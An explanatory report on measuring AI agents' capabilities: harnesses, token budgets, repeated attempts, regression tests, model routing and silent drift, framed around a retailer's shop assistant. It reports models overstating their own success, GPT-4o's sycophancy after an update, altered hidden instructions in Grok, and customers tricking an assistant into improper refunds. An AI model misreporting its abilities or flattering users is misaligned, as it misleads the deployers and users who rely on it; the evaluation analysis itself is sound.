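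Anthropic compares the length of turns in its data with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50 per cent success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile of turns was about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two measures are not directly comparable, and the roughly sevenfold gap between them does not measure how much of the model's ability users left unused. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time the model ran, so a five-hour job that the model finished in 20 minutes would appear in Anthropic's data as a 20-minute turn. METR's tests also had no users to interrupt the model and no real consequences, and many businesses would not accept a 50 per cent success rate.

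Claude Code's use by Anthropic's own staff is better evidence for the overhang. Between August and December 2025, staff gave it more freedom, cutting their average interventions per session from 5.4 to 3.3, and its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, although a model judged which sessions had succeeded.

An overhang can exist even when users judge the model correctly. A bank may know that an agent could work alone for an hour and still insist on approving each payment. The data also come almost entirely from programmers, who can run code to see whether it works. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If people with that much practice leave abilities unused, a shop manager who reads twenty transcripts a week probably knows about far fewer of the things the model can do.

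OpenAI claims that its models can do much more than most people, companies and countries use them for, and calls this gap "capability overhang". In its December 2025 report on enterprise use, OpenAI reported that among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise in a given month, 19 per cent had never used its data analysis, 14 per cent its reasoning models and 12 per cent its search.

Both companies earn more when customers use their models more, so they have an interest in telling customers that they are missing out. The counts may be accurate, but a capability that an employee hasn't used isn't necessarily one they would find useful. An employee who has never tried data analysis, for example, may have no data to analyse. Usage figures can't show whether a capability would be useful, but a retailer could test this with little effort by giving the assistant some real invoices whose totals it already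 knows.

### Asking the model

When a deployer asks a model what it can do, the answer may be wrong, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) reports an experiment in which models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

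Barkan and colleagues then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each of which paid a dollar if the model completed a task and cost it a dollar if it failed. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. After some failures, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 turned down more contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour. None of the models completely lost its overconfidence.

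Newer studies have found similar results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review finished attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks, each made by an agent running on the same model. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked for predictions before the work began, on 100 tasks in which an agent types commands into a computer.

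| Model | Study | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Kaddour and colleagues | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Kaddour and colleagues | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kaddour and colleagues | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Suvarna and colleagues | about 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | Suvarna and colleagues | about 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Suvarna and colleagues | about 80% | 42% |

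The last two are small models that can run on an ordinary computer, and they overestimated their own performance more than the larger GLM-5.2 did. Qwen3.5-9B's forecast is close to the 85 per cent of tasks that it solved at least once in 32 attempts, but this may be a coincidence. Its forecasts for individual tasks could be badly wrong. On one task from a harder test, it predicted an 88 per cent chance of success and then failed all 32 times.

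Researchers disagree about whether models judge their own performance more accurately after a task than before it. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as agents that carry out physical tasks, and all eight were more accurate afterwards, though they generally still overestimated how much they had completed. Kaddour and colleagues found that predictions made beforehand were slightly more accurate, though the difference could be due to chance. They suggest that plausible-looking code makes the reviewing model more confident. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this only lowered the estimates for good and bad work alike, and a simple statistical correction worked better.

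Models can also change their answer about whether they can do a task when researchers alter the task slightly. In *Mirage of Mastery* (2025), they did so in more than 45 per cent of cases.

Asking a model how it will behave is no more reliable. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how they would act in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give up a correct answer under pressure. The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. But answers about "capable AI agents in general" matched the models' own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, so the models seemed to be describing AI assistants as a group. Recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were no better at describing themselves in particular.

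This matters for the retailer because its software firm has fine-tuned the model. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned a model on records of its own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, and the model then partly described how it had behaved before the training. The retailer's assistant might describe a typical chatbot fairly well but leave out whatever the firm's training had changed.

Training may help an agent predict its own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small agent for stating a confidence that matched its results. In two text-based test environments, it learned to signal early which tasks it was likely to fail, but it did not clearly learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

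An agent's behavior may be a better guide to its abilities than its own predictions. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Models seem less prone to deny abilities that they have, at least in programming. In the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, when the work was successful, only 11 per cent of the models' predictions put the chance of success below 30 per cent. But if a manager asks the retailer's assistant whether it can write programs, its instructions may lead it to reply that it can only help with orders. She also might not think to ask about programming.

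## Why the same model scores higher with more time, tools and attempts

If the manager doesn't want to rely on the assistant's own account of what it can do, she can ask an engineer to test it. The result will depend on the model, but also on how he words the tasks, which tools he connects, how many tokens he allows, how the harness handles a long record of work, and how many attempts he counts. Together these choices can change the result a great deal. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of 169 programming tasks in which a package of harness changes raised the number a model completed from 43 to 72, though that result doesn't show which of the changes caused the improvement.

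### Instructions and tools

A model can fail a task because the instructions leave out something the marker expects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) revised a benchmark in which agents change existing software and hidden tests check the result. One task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the agent's program couldn't read an application's name, it had to use the folder name without the ending ".app" to pass the hidden test, but the instructions didn't include this rule. Every set-up the researchers had tried on the old version failed. After engineers added the missing rule, all five systems in the new comparison passed. The retailer's engineer could make the same mistake by asking the assistant to "sort out" a late order and marking it wrong for not offering a voucher.

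Tools matter most when the model has no other way to do the job. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests models' judgments about scientific ideas. On one family of questions, accuracy was near zero when models had to answer immediately, and about two thirds when they could work through the evidence with tools. But in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) removed the file-editing tools from the programming agent Claude Code and, in a separate test, its command line. Each time, Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual total on 45 hard programming tasks, presumably because it could use the remaining tools instead. The retailer's assistant has no substitute for its order lookup, so removing the lookup would make the assistant useless for most questions.

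A harness can also do so much of the task that the score measures little of the model's own ability. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left those decisions to the models and compared the records with the correct ones, which the original scoring had not done. The scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

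### The token budget

Token use grows faster than the number of steps, because the harness normally sends the model the whole record so far at each step, and those tokens count against the token budget again. If every step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, ten steps use 55,000 tokens and fifty steps use 1,275,000, about 23 times as many.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how models' scores change with more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. It also draws on the institute's earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, which bring the total to twelve models.

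In the main experiment, all models ran in the same simple harness and could submit an answer, reconsider and submit another. Each model had ten runs at every task. In five runs, the harness reported whether each answer was right, and in the other five it only confirmed receipt. The table compares the largest budget testers usually allow with the budget in this study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain |
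|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

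The gains in mathematics and on the expert questions varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only twelve tasks.

The table shows only small gains on the two software benchmarks because it starts from the most generous budgets in common use, 7 million and 16 million tokens, by which point most of the improvement has already happened. AISI's own summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports a larger gain from a lower starting point. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these two benchmarks by about 25 per cent, so a tester who stops at 1 million tokens misses a good deal of the improvement.

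On the institute's short hacking tasks, success rates kept rising as the token limit increased. Agents needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8 per cent of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some of those. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

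More tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program and reading the error message. AISI suggests this is why extra tokens did so little for the medical conversations. An AI shop assistant can check an invoice total but not whether an apology will satisfy a customer.

McFadyen and colleagues also score generously. They count a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on the medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The furniture retailer's customers see only the assistant's final answer, so the retailer may not get the whole gain.

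### Why the understatement grows

Tasks that take people longer generally take agents more tokens. AISI estimates that agents use thousands of tokens on work that would take a person one minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

Too small a budget barely affects a weak model's score, because the model would have failed the long tasks anyway. Suppose a test has 60 short tasks and 40 long ones, and the budget is too small for the long ones. An older model solves 50 short tasks and would solve no long ones on any budget, so its score of 50 is accurate. A newer model solves 55 short tasks and could solve 30 long ones with a larger budget, so it scores 55 instead of 85. The test shows a 5-point improvement when the real one is 35 points.

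AISI found the same pattern on hacking tasks. It measured each model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend in horizons over the past year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. In mathematics, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget rose.

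Earlier models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly didn't help them. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, though they did not always need fewer tokens. A retailer may have been right that three or four steps were enough for its old model, but the same limit could now hide much of what the replacement can do.

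The trend doesn't extend to every kind of extra effort. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget among ten separate runs, newer models generally gained less than older ones, apparently because they made better use of a single long run. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that, across ten models, longer runs stopped helping after a point. It left out methods that compress the record of earlier work, like those McFadyen and colleagues used to keep long runs going.

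### Memory during a long run

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. When the record of a task outgrows the window, the harness has to drop some of it or replace earlier parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Compaction makes long runs possible, but the agent may lose information it needs.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compares five compaction methods with three leading models on long tasks. None did better than the default, in which the model writes its own summary. Methods that discarded more text lowered the scores of some models by up to 20 points but did not lower the scores of others. Discarding text did less harm on these tasks because the goal stayed fixed and the agent could reopen the files containing its work. An instruction that appeared only in the discarded text was harder to recover.

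A fault in this part of the harness can look like a weakness in the model. *T1* (2026), an account of training agents for long tasks, describes a configuration error that caused 98.3 per cent of attempts at a full summary to fail. After each failure, the harness kept only a short fragment of the record, so agents repeated work they had finished, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

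Compaction can also make an agent less consistent. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that, after repeated compression, agents succeeded only some of the time on tasks they had previously solved reliably. A single trial could easily miss that change. At the retailer, an employee might tell the assistant at the start of a long session not to issue refunds without a photograph. If the summary leaves out this instruction, the assistant may follow it for the first thirty orders and then stop.

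### Counting attempts

Language models usually give different answers when they try the same task again, so a model that fails once may succeed later. If its chance of success is p on every attempt, and no attempt affects another, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of completing a task on each run. Over 20 runs, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take 59 runs.

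The expected cost of a success is the average cost of a run, c, divided by the chance of success:

expected cost = c / p

In this example, the average cost per success is $10 / 0.05 = $200, but someone who spends $200 on 20 runs still has a 36 per cent chance of no successes. The cost per run, c, has to include failed runs, which often cost more than successful ones because they continue until they reach a limit.

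Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* applies the second formula to hacking tests. On one challenge, a model succeeded in only 1.7 per cent of runs, but at $3.81 a run, each success cost about $224, which many criminals could afford. Cost per success is most useful when an attacker can keep trying without consequences. If a failed attempt would alert the target, the chance of succeeding on the first try matters more.

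The largest token budget for each run is not necessarily the best. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more runs reach the goal. It then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

A tester who sees no successes also can't conclude that p is zero, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 60 per cent of the time. Even 20 straight failures are compatible with a p of up to about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

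### When the formula is wrong

The formula applies to one task with a fixed chance of success, and it can give a badly wrong answer when applied to an average over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves one of twenty tasks and never solves the other nineteen. Its average success rate is 5 per cent on the first attempt, and the share of tasks solved will still be 5 per cent after 20 attempts at each.

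Real tests fall between these extremes. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), an agent solved 37.9 per cent of game-programming tasks on the first attempt and 62.1 per cent within three. Applying the formula to the average first-attempt rate predicts 76 per cent. In *AOI* (2026), which concerns faults in cloud computing systems, success rose from 31.4 per cent with one attempt to 51.2 per cent with two, close to the predicted 53. With five attempts it reached 66.3 per cent, well short of the predicted 85. The first retry succeeded on many tasks that had been near misses, and most of the remaining tasks were probably too hard.

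Attempts can also fail for a shared reason, such as a missing tool or a misleading instruction, so switching to another model may not help. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tests programming agents on long chains of requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request in 44.6 per cent of cases, compared with the 5.4 per cent expected if their failures were unrelated.

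One attempt may also change the conditions for the next. If the assistant issues a refund and then crashes before recording it, a second attempt may pay the customer again. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of business software, therefore counts a run as successful only if the final database contains all the right changes and no others.

If one of several attempts is right, the deployer still needs a way to recognise it. When the task is to write a program, an automatic test can separate good attempts from bad ones. The retailer has no such test for replies to angry customers, so ten drafts that include one good reply may be no more useful than a single draft.

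For routine work, the retailer needs the assistant to succeed every time. If the chance of one success is p, the chance of k in a row is p^k, so an assistant that handles 90 per cent of requests correctly has only a 35 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right. Counting tasks completed at least once can rank models differently from counting tasks completed every time. *Bank-World* (2026) gave two models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while Opus completed 17 at least once and six every time. Gemini's result would worry someone asking what a persistent fraudster might achieve, but a bank looking for dependable help would prefer Opus.

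### How much the harness matters

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much the harness affects results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) reported that changing the harness moved one model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. Dan and colleagues (October 2026) found that the harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variance in outcomes on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

Starace tested five models with three different harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another had it write a plan and then carry it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56 per cent with the simplest harness and 84 per cent with the planner, actor and reviewer. GPT-5.5's scores differed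 by only 6 points.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs interrupted by a faulty connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest harness also used a web browser, while the other two used web search and a text editor. Opus's score rose by similar amounts with each of those two, so the tools may explain much of the gap. Starace had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have made up for a simple harness.

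Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The gap between scores in the best and worst harness was less than 2 points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but 7.5 points for Inkling. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

The type of task partly explains the difference. All three harnesses in the programming study let the model run commands and test its work, and most scores were above 90 per cent, so a better harness could not raise them much. GAIA's questions depend more on finding information, and the harnesses gave the model different ways to look for it.

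The rest of the explanation is that a share of variance and a difference in scores measure different things. Dan and colleagues analysed the variation in whether individual runs succeeded. The task explained 31.7 per cent of it, the model 2.65 per cent, the harness 0.29 per cent, and particular pairings of model and harness 0.36 per cent. The other 65 per cent remained unexplained, because a model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next.

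On this scale, even a large effect looks small. If half the runs use each of two harnesses, the share of variance that the harness explains is:

share = (d / 2)² / (m(1 − m))

Here d is the difference between the two success rates and m is their average. For Opus's scores of 84 and 56 per cent, d is 0.28 and m is 0.70, so the share is 0.0196 / 0.21, or about 9 per cent. A retailer would notice a 28-point improvement, but more than 90 per cent of the variation between single runs would come from other factors.

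The choice of method matters just as much. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides up the variation in whole benchmark scores, where most of the luck of single runs averages out, and counts the effects of particular pairings of model and harness as part of the harness's share. For the nine scores that Dan and colleagues report, this method attributes about 20 per cent of the variation to the harness, although the 0.3 per cent came from the same data. Some of the 20 per cent is chance, because each combination ran only once.

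Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, and repeated runs of the same set-up to see how much of a harness effect might be luck. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13 per cent, and so did repeating the run. Changing the model changed 26 per cent. But they also found real effects in particular pairings of model and harness. With one model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably in part because it doesn't continue a reply that the length limit has cut off. With another model, OpenCode led one of the other harnesses by 14 points on the hard tasks. For one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

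Wider comparisons give mixed results too. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a test on scientific problems, changing the harness raised one model's score by 11 points, about twice as much as either change of model in the comparison. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how similarly models ranked under different harnesses. Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks, where 1 means the rankings were identical. They also found that a harness can change which tasks a model solves without raising its average score.

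The most relevant result for the retailer comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that switching among four harnesses changed the same model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and also changed the ranking of models. A harness effect found in programming, or the lack of one, may not carry over to a deployer's own work.

### When the retailer raises a limit or adds a tool

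Suppose the retailer raises the assistant's limit from four steps to fifty and gives it a tool for running short programs. The two changes may improve its performance more together than either would alone, because an assistant with the tool but only four steps has little chance to read an error message and correct its work.

The engineer could test all four combinations: the old set-up, the higher limit alone, the tool alone, and both. Running 20 tasks five times on each combination would take 400 runs and cost 200 euros at 50 cents a run. He should use a copy of the payment software so that the tests don't send real money. Running the old set-up twice would show how much the scores vary by chance. A few runs at a hundred steps would show whether performance is still rising at fifty, in which case the next increase in the limit will add abilities too. These tests cover only tasks that somebody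 has thought of, so looking for other abilities takes different methods.

He should also score the results according to what is at stake. For invoice totals, he needs to know how often the assistant is right in all five runs. For improper refunds, even one in five runs is a warning, because a customer can open as many chats as he likes and the retailer pays for the tokens. If a trick works in 5 per cent of chats and the attempts are independent, a customer who tries it 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting an improper refund. Halving the rate with better instructions would still leave the customer a 40 per cent chance. A limit in the payment software on each customer's total refunds would cap the loss however many times the customer tried.

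## What changes when the underlying model is replaced

The engineer's results apply to the model he tested. If the assistant runs on another model next month, the assistant's abilities may change even if its instructions, tools and limits stay the same. How easily the retailer can notice the change depends on how the model is replaced.

### Four kinds of replacement

In an announced upgrade, the developer releases a new model and each customer decides when to switch. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. It planned to extend access over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and to companies that rent the model directly or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. A deployer that rents a specific model by name can usually keep the old one for a while and test both on the same tasks.

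When a developer retires a model version, the deployer has to switch to another by a known date. After that date, a deployer without a downloaded copy can no longer run the old model, so it can only compare the new model against outputs it saved from the old one.

A developer or host can change what runs under a model's name without announcing it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which became unusually agreeable in April 2025. OpenAI later blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and it reversed the change within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

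With routing, one name covers several models, and software sends each request to one of them. A customer's question about sofas might go to one model, and a question about whether a wood preservative is poisonous might go to another.

### Routing in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, programs that screen requests for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier blocked a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead.

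Anthropic first planned to make Fable 5's help less effective on requests about building leading AI models. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, the company wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. AI researchers objected, and Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the company's retreat on 10 June. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that under the new policy such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason. Under the original policy, a deployer testing Fable 5 on this kind of work could have underestimated the model and found nothing in its logs to explain the poor results.

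Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier declines a request, the deployer receives a normal response rather than an error. The response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and labels the policy area. The deployer can then set up a retry on another Claude model. Code that checks only for errors may treat the refusal as an ordinary answer. The bill can help the deployer tell which model answered, because Anthropic charges for a fallback answer at the rate of the model that wrote it.

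Which requests go to the fallback model can also change. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own platform on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow, so for a time the same request could be handled differently on different platforms. By then, the fallback for biology was Opus 5. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it introduced a new classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Treatment can also vary by user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

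Routing complicates test scores. If a share f of tasks goes to the fallback model, the measured success rate is:

measured rate = (1 − f) · a + f · b

Suppose the main model succeeds on 80 per cent of the tasks it keeps, the fallback model succeeds on 50 per cent of the tasks it receives, and 35 per cent of tasks fall back. The measured success rate is then 69.5 per cent. If the developer narrows the classifier that sends tasks to the fallback model so that only 5 per cent fall back, and both models' success rates stay the same, the measured rate rises to 78.5 per cent without any change to either model.

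*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers scored Fable 5 when it refused a request and a fallback model answered instead. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers and published a blended score. Vals AI published one set of scores with fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. The switch was recorded in a separate log, so someone reading only the response would have missed it.

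The retailer's engineer should therefore record which model wrote each answer. He should also choose the fallback settings before a test. AISI's evaluation software, for example, lets testers specify up to three fallback models and the order in which to try them.

### Why regression tests miss gains

A software team normally checks a replacement model with regression tests, a fixed set of tasks that it reruns after every change to make sure that what used to work still does. Teams build these sets mostly from tasks the product already handles correctly, so the tests are good at revealing losses but can show almost no improvement.

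For a set of N tasks, the change in score is:

change = (G − L) / N

G is the number of tasks the old model failed and the new one passes, and L is the number the old model passed and the new one fails. G can't exceed the number of tasks the old model failed, so if the old model passed 98 tasks out of 100, the score can rise by at most 2 points, however much better the new model is.

Suppose the retailer's old model and its replacement both pass 98 of 100 regression tests. An engineer has also kept 50 other tasks that the old model always failed, such as adding up a six-page invoice or finding duplicate orders in a long spreadsheet. The new model completes 30 of them. Across all 150 tasks, the number of successes has risen from 98 to 128, and the success rate from 65 to 85 per cent. The regression tests show none of this improvement, so the manager, who looks only at them, concludes that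 nothing has changed and approves the swap.

Even if the two models have equal totals, the new one may pass both tasks that the old one failed and fail two that the old one passed. The manager would want to know if one of the new failures is a refund issued without the required photograph, so the engineer should compare the results task by task.

Public benchmarks have the same ceiling. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A far more capable successor could gain at most 2 points on the first and none on the second.

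### A file of failed tasks

The remedy is to save the cases where a model failed and rerun them whenever the model is replaced. The retailer already generates such cases whenever it abandons a trial or an employee has to take over a conversation from the assistant. The saved cases should include the two invoices that an earlier model added up wrongly in 2025 and any complaint that the assistant could not follow to the end.

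For each task, the engineer should save the exact request, its accompanying data, the tools, the token budget, the model's name, the date, the failed answer, and a rule for marking new answers. Without the rule, whoever runs the task two years later may not know what a correct answer looks like.

Some of a model's failures protect the retailer. If the old model could never work out how to split a 900-euro payment into five refunds of 180 euros, the company may have been relying on that inability without realising it. The engineer can add this task to the file and run it on a copy of the payment software. The new model could save staff time if it passes the invoice task, but the permissions need attention if it passes the refund task.

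Luck can distort the file of failed tasks. If the old model completes a certain kind of task 30 per cent of the time, it will fail most of these tasks on a single attempt, and those failures will go into the file. If the engineer then reruns the same model once on the filed tasks, it will pass about 30 per cent of them and seem to have improved. He can reduce this error by trying each task several times before filing it, and correct for the rest by rerunning the old model alongside the new one. The regression set has the opposite bias. If each of its tasks was added after one success, and the old model's true success rate on them is 90 per cent, it will score about 90 per cent on a rerun and seem to have got worse.

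The engineer should run the failed tasks at the old token limit and again at a much higher one, since newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. Running two models five times each on 50 tasks costs 250 euros per limit, at 50 cents a run. Once a model passes a task reliably, the task can move to the regression set, which is used to check whether later models can still do it. The engineer then needs to add new, harder tasks that the model fails, or the file of failed tasks will also become too easy to measure improvement.

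### From no successes to success in every run

The gain on previously failed tasks can be much larger than 60 points. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported how three OpenAI models performed on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. The table combines AISI's results with the run counts, times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

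| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI spent five months building the network with a security company and, unlike in its earlier ranges, did not deliberately leave a way in. Its chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. If specialists in testing these models were surprised, a retailer has little hope of predicting from the previous model's record how a replacement will perform.

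The result does not show what an ordinary customer could do with either Astra model. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

Easier tests of the same upgrade showed a smaller change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on short, separate challenges. Average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks, from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and from 51 to 52 per cent in evading detection. Someone who had seen only these figures might have called the upgrade modest. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so its success in every run on AISI's network does not mean it would succeed against every network.

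Arithmetic may partly explain such jumps. If a single failure ruins a job of 50 steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the chance of finishing from about 0.5 per cent to 60.5 per cent. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 9 points. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so this calculation is too strict, but it shows why a regression set of short questions is a poor guide to performance on long jobs. The retailer's file should include jobs that take dozens of steps, such as rebuilding a large order after several deliveries have gone wrong.

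### Drift under one name

A model can become more capable without getting a new name. AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier checkpoint completed one simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6. With so few attempts, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The later checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence because no model had completed that one before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases".

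Concern about drift goes back at least to 2023, when Chen and colleagues asked versions of ChatGPT from different months the same questions and found that its behaviour had changed. Developers now offer dated versions, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which customers generally treat as fixed.

Ristea and Mavroudis checked that assumption against the codes OpenAI attached to some responses to identify the configuration behind them. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of change. Between March and May 2026, the researchers repeatedly sent the same request from the same account and collected 69,600 codes for six model names, four of them dated. If each dated version had run on one fixed configuration, it should have returned one code. The dated version with the fewest codes returned 37, and another returned 163. The most common code for each of the six names accounted for less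 than a fifth of its responses.

The model itself may not have changed 163 times, because the code can also reflect hardware and serving software. OpenAI does not say exactly what the code covers. An alert for every new code would go off constantly, so it would be useless to a retailer that wants to know whether its model has changed. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

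Hosts can change a model's hidden instructions as well as the model itself. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered hidden instructions. Grok's developer, xAI, attributed two to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

### How to tell that a model has changed

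If the supplier's labels don't help, the retailer can look for a change in the model's replies. The same model often words its reply differently each time, so comparing two answers isn't enough. The retailer needs a statistical test to distinguish a real difference from this ordinary variation.

A two-sample test compares two collections of replies to the same prompts to check for a change in the model. One collection comes from the service now, and the other from a trusted copy of the model or from the same service at an earlier date. The tester measures how far apart the collections are, then pools the replies and repeats the measurement on many random splits. If the original collections are further apart than almost all the random ones, the tester concludes that the original two come from different distributions.

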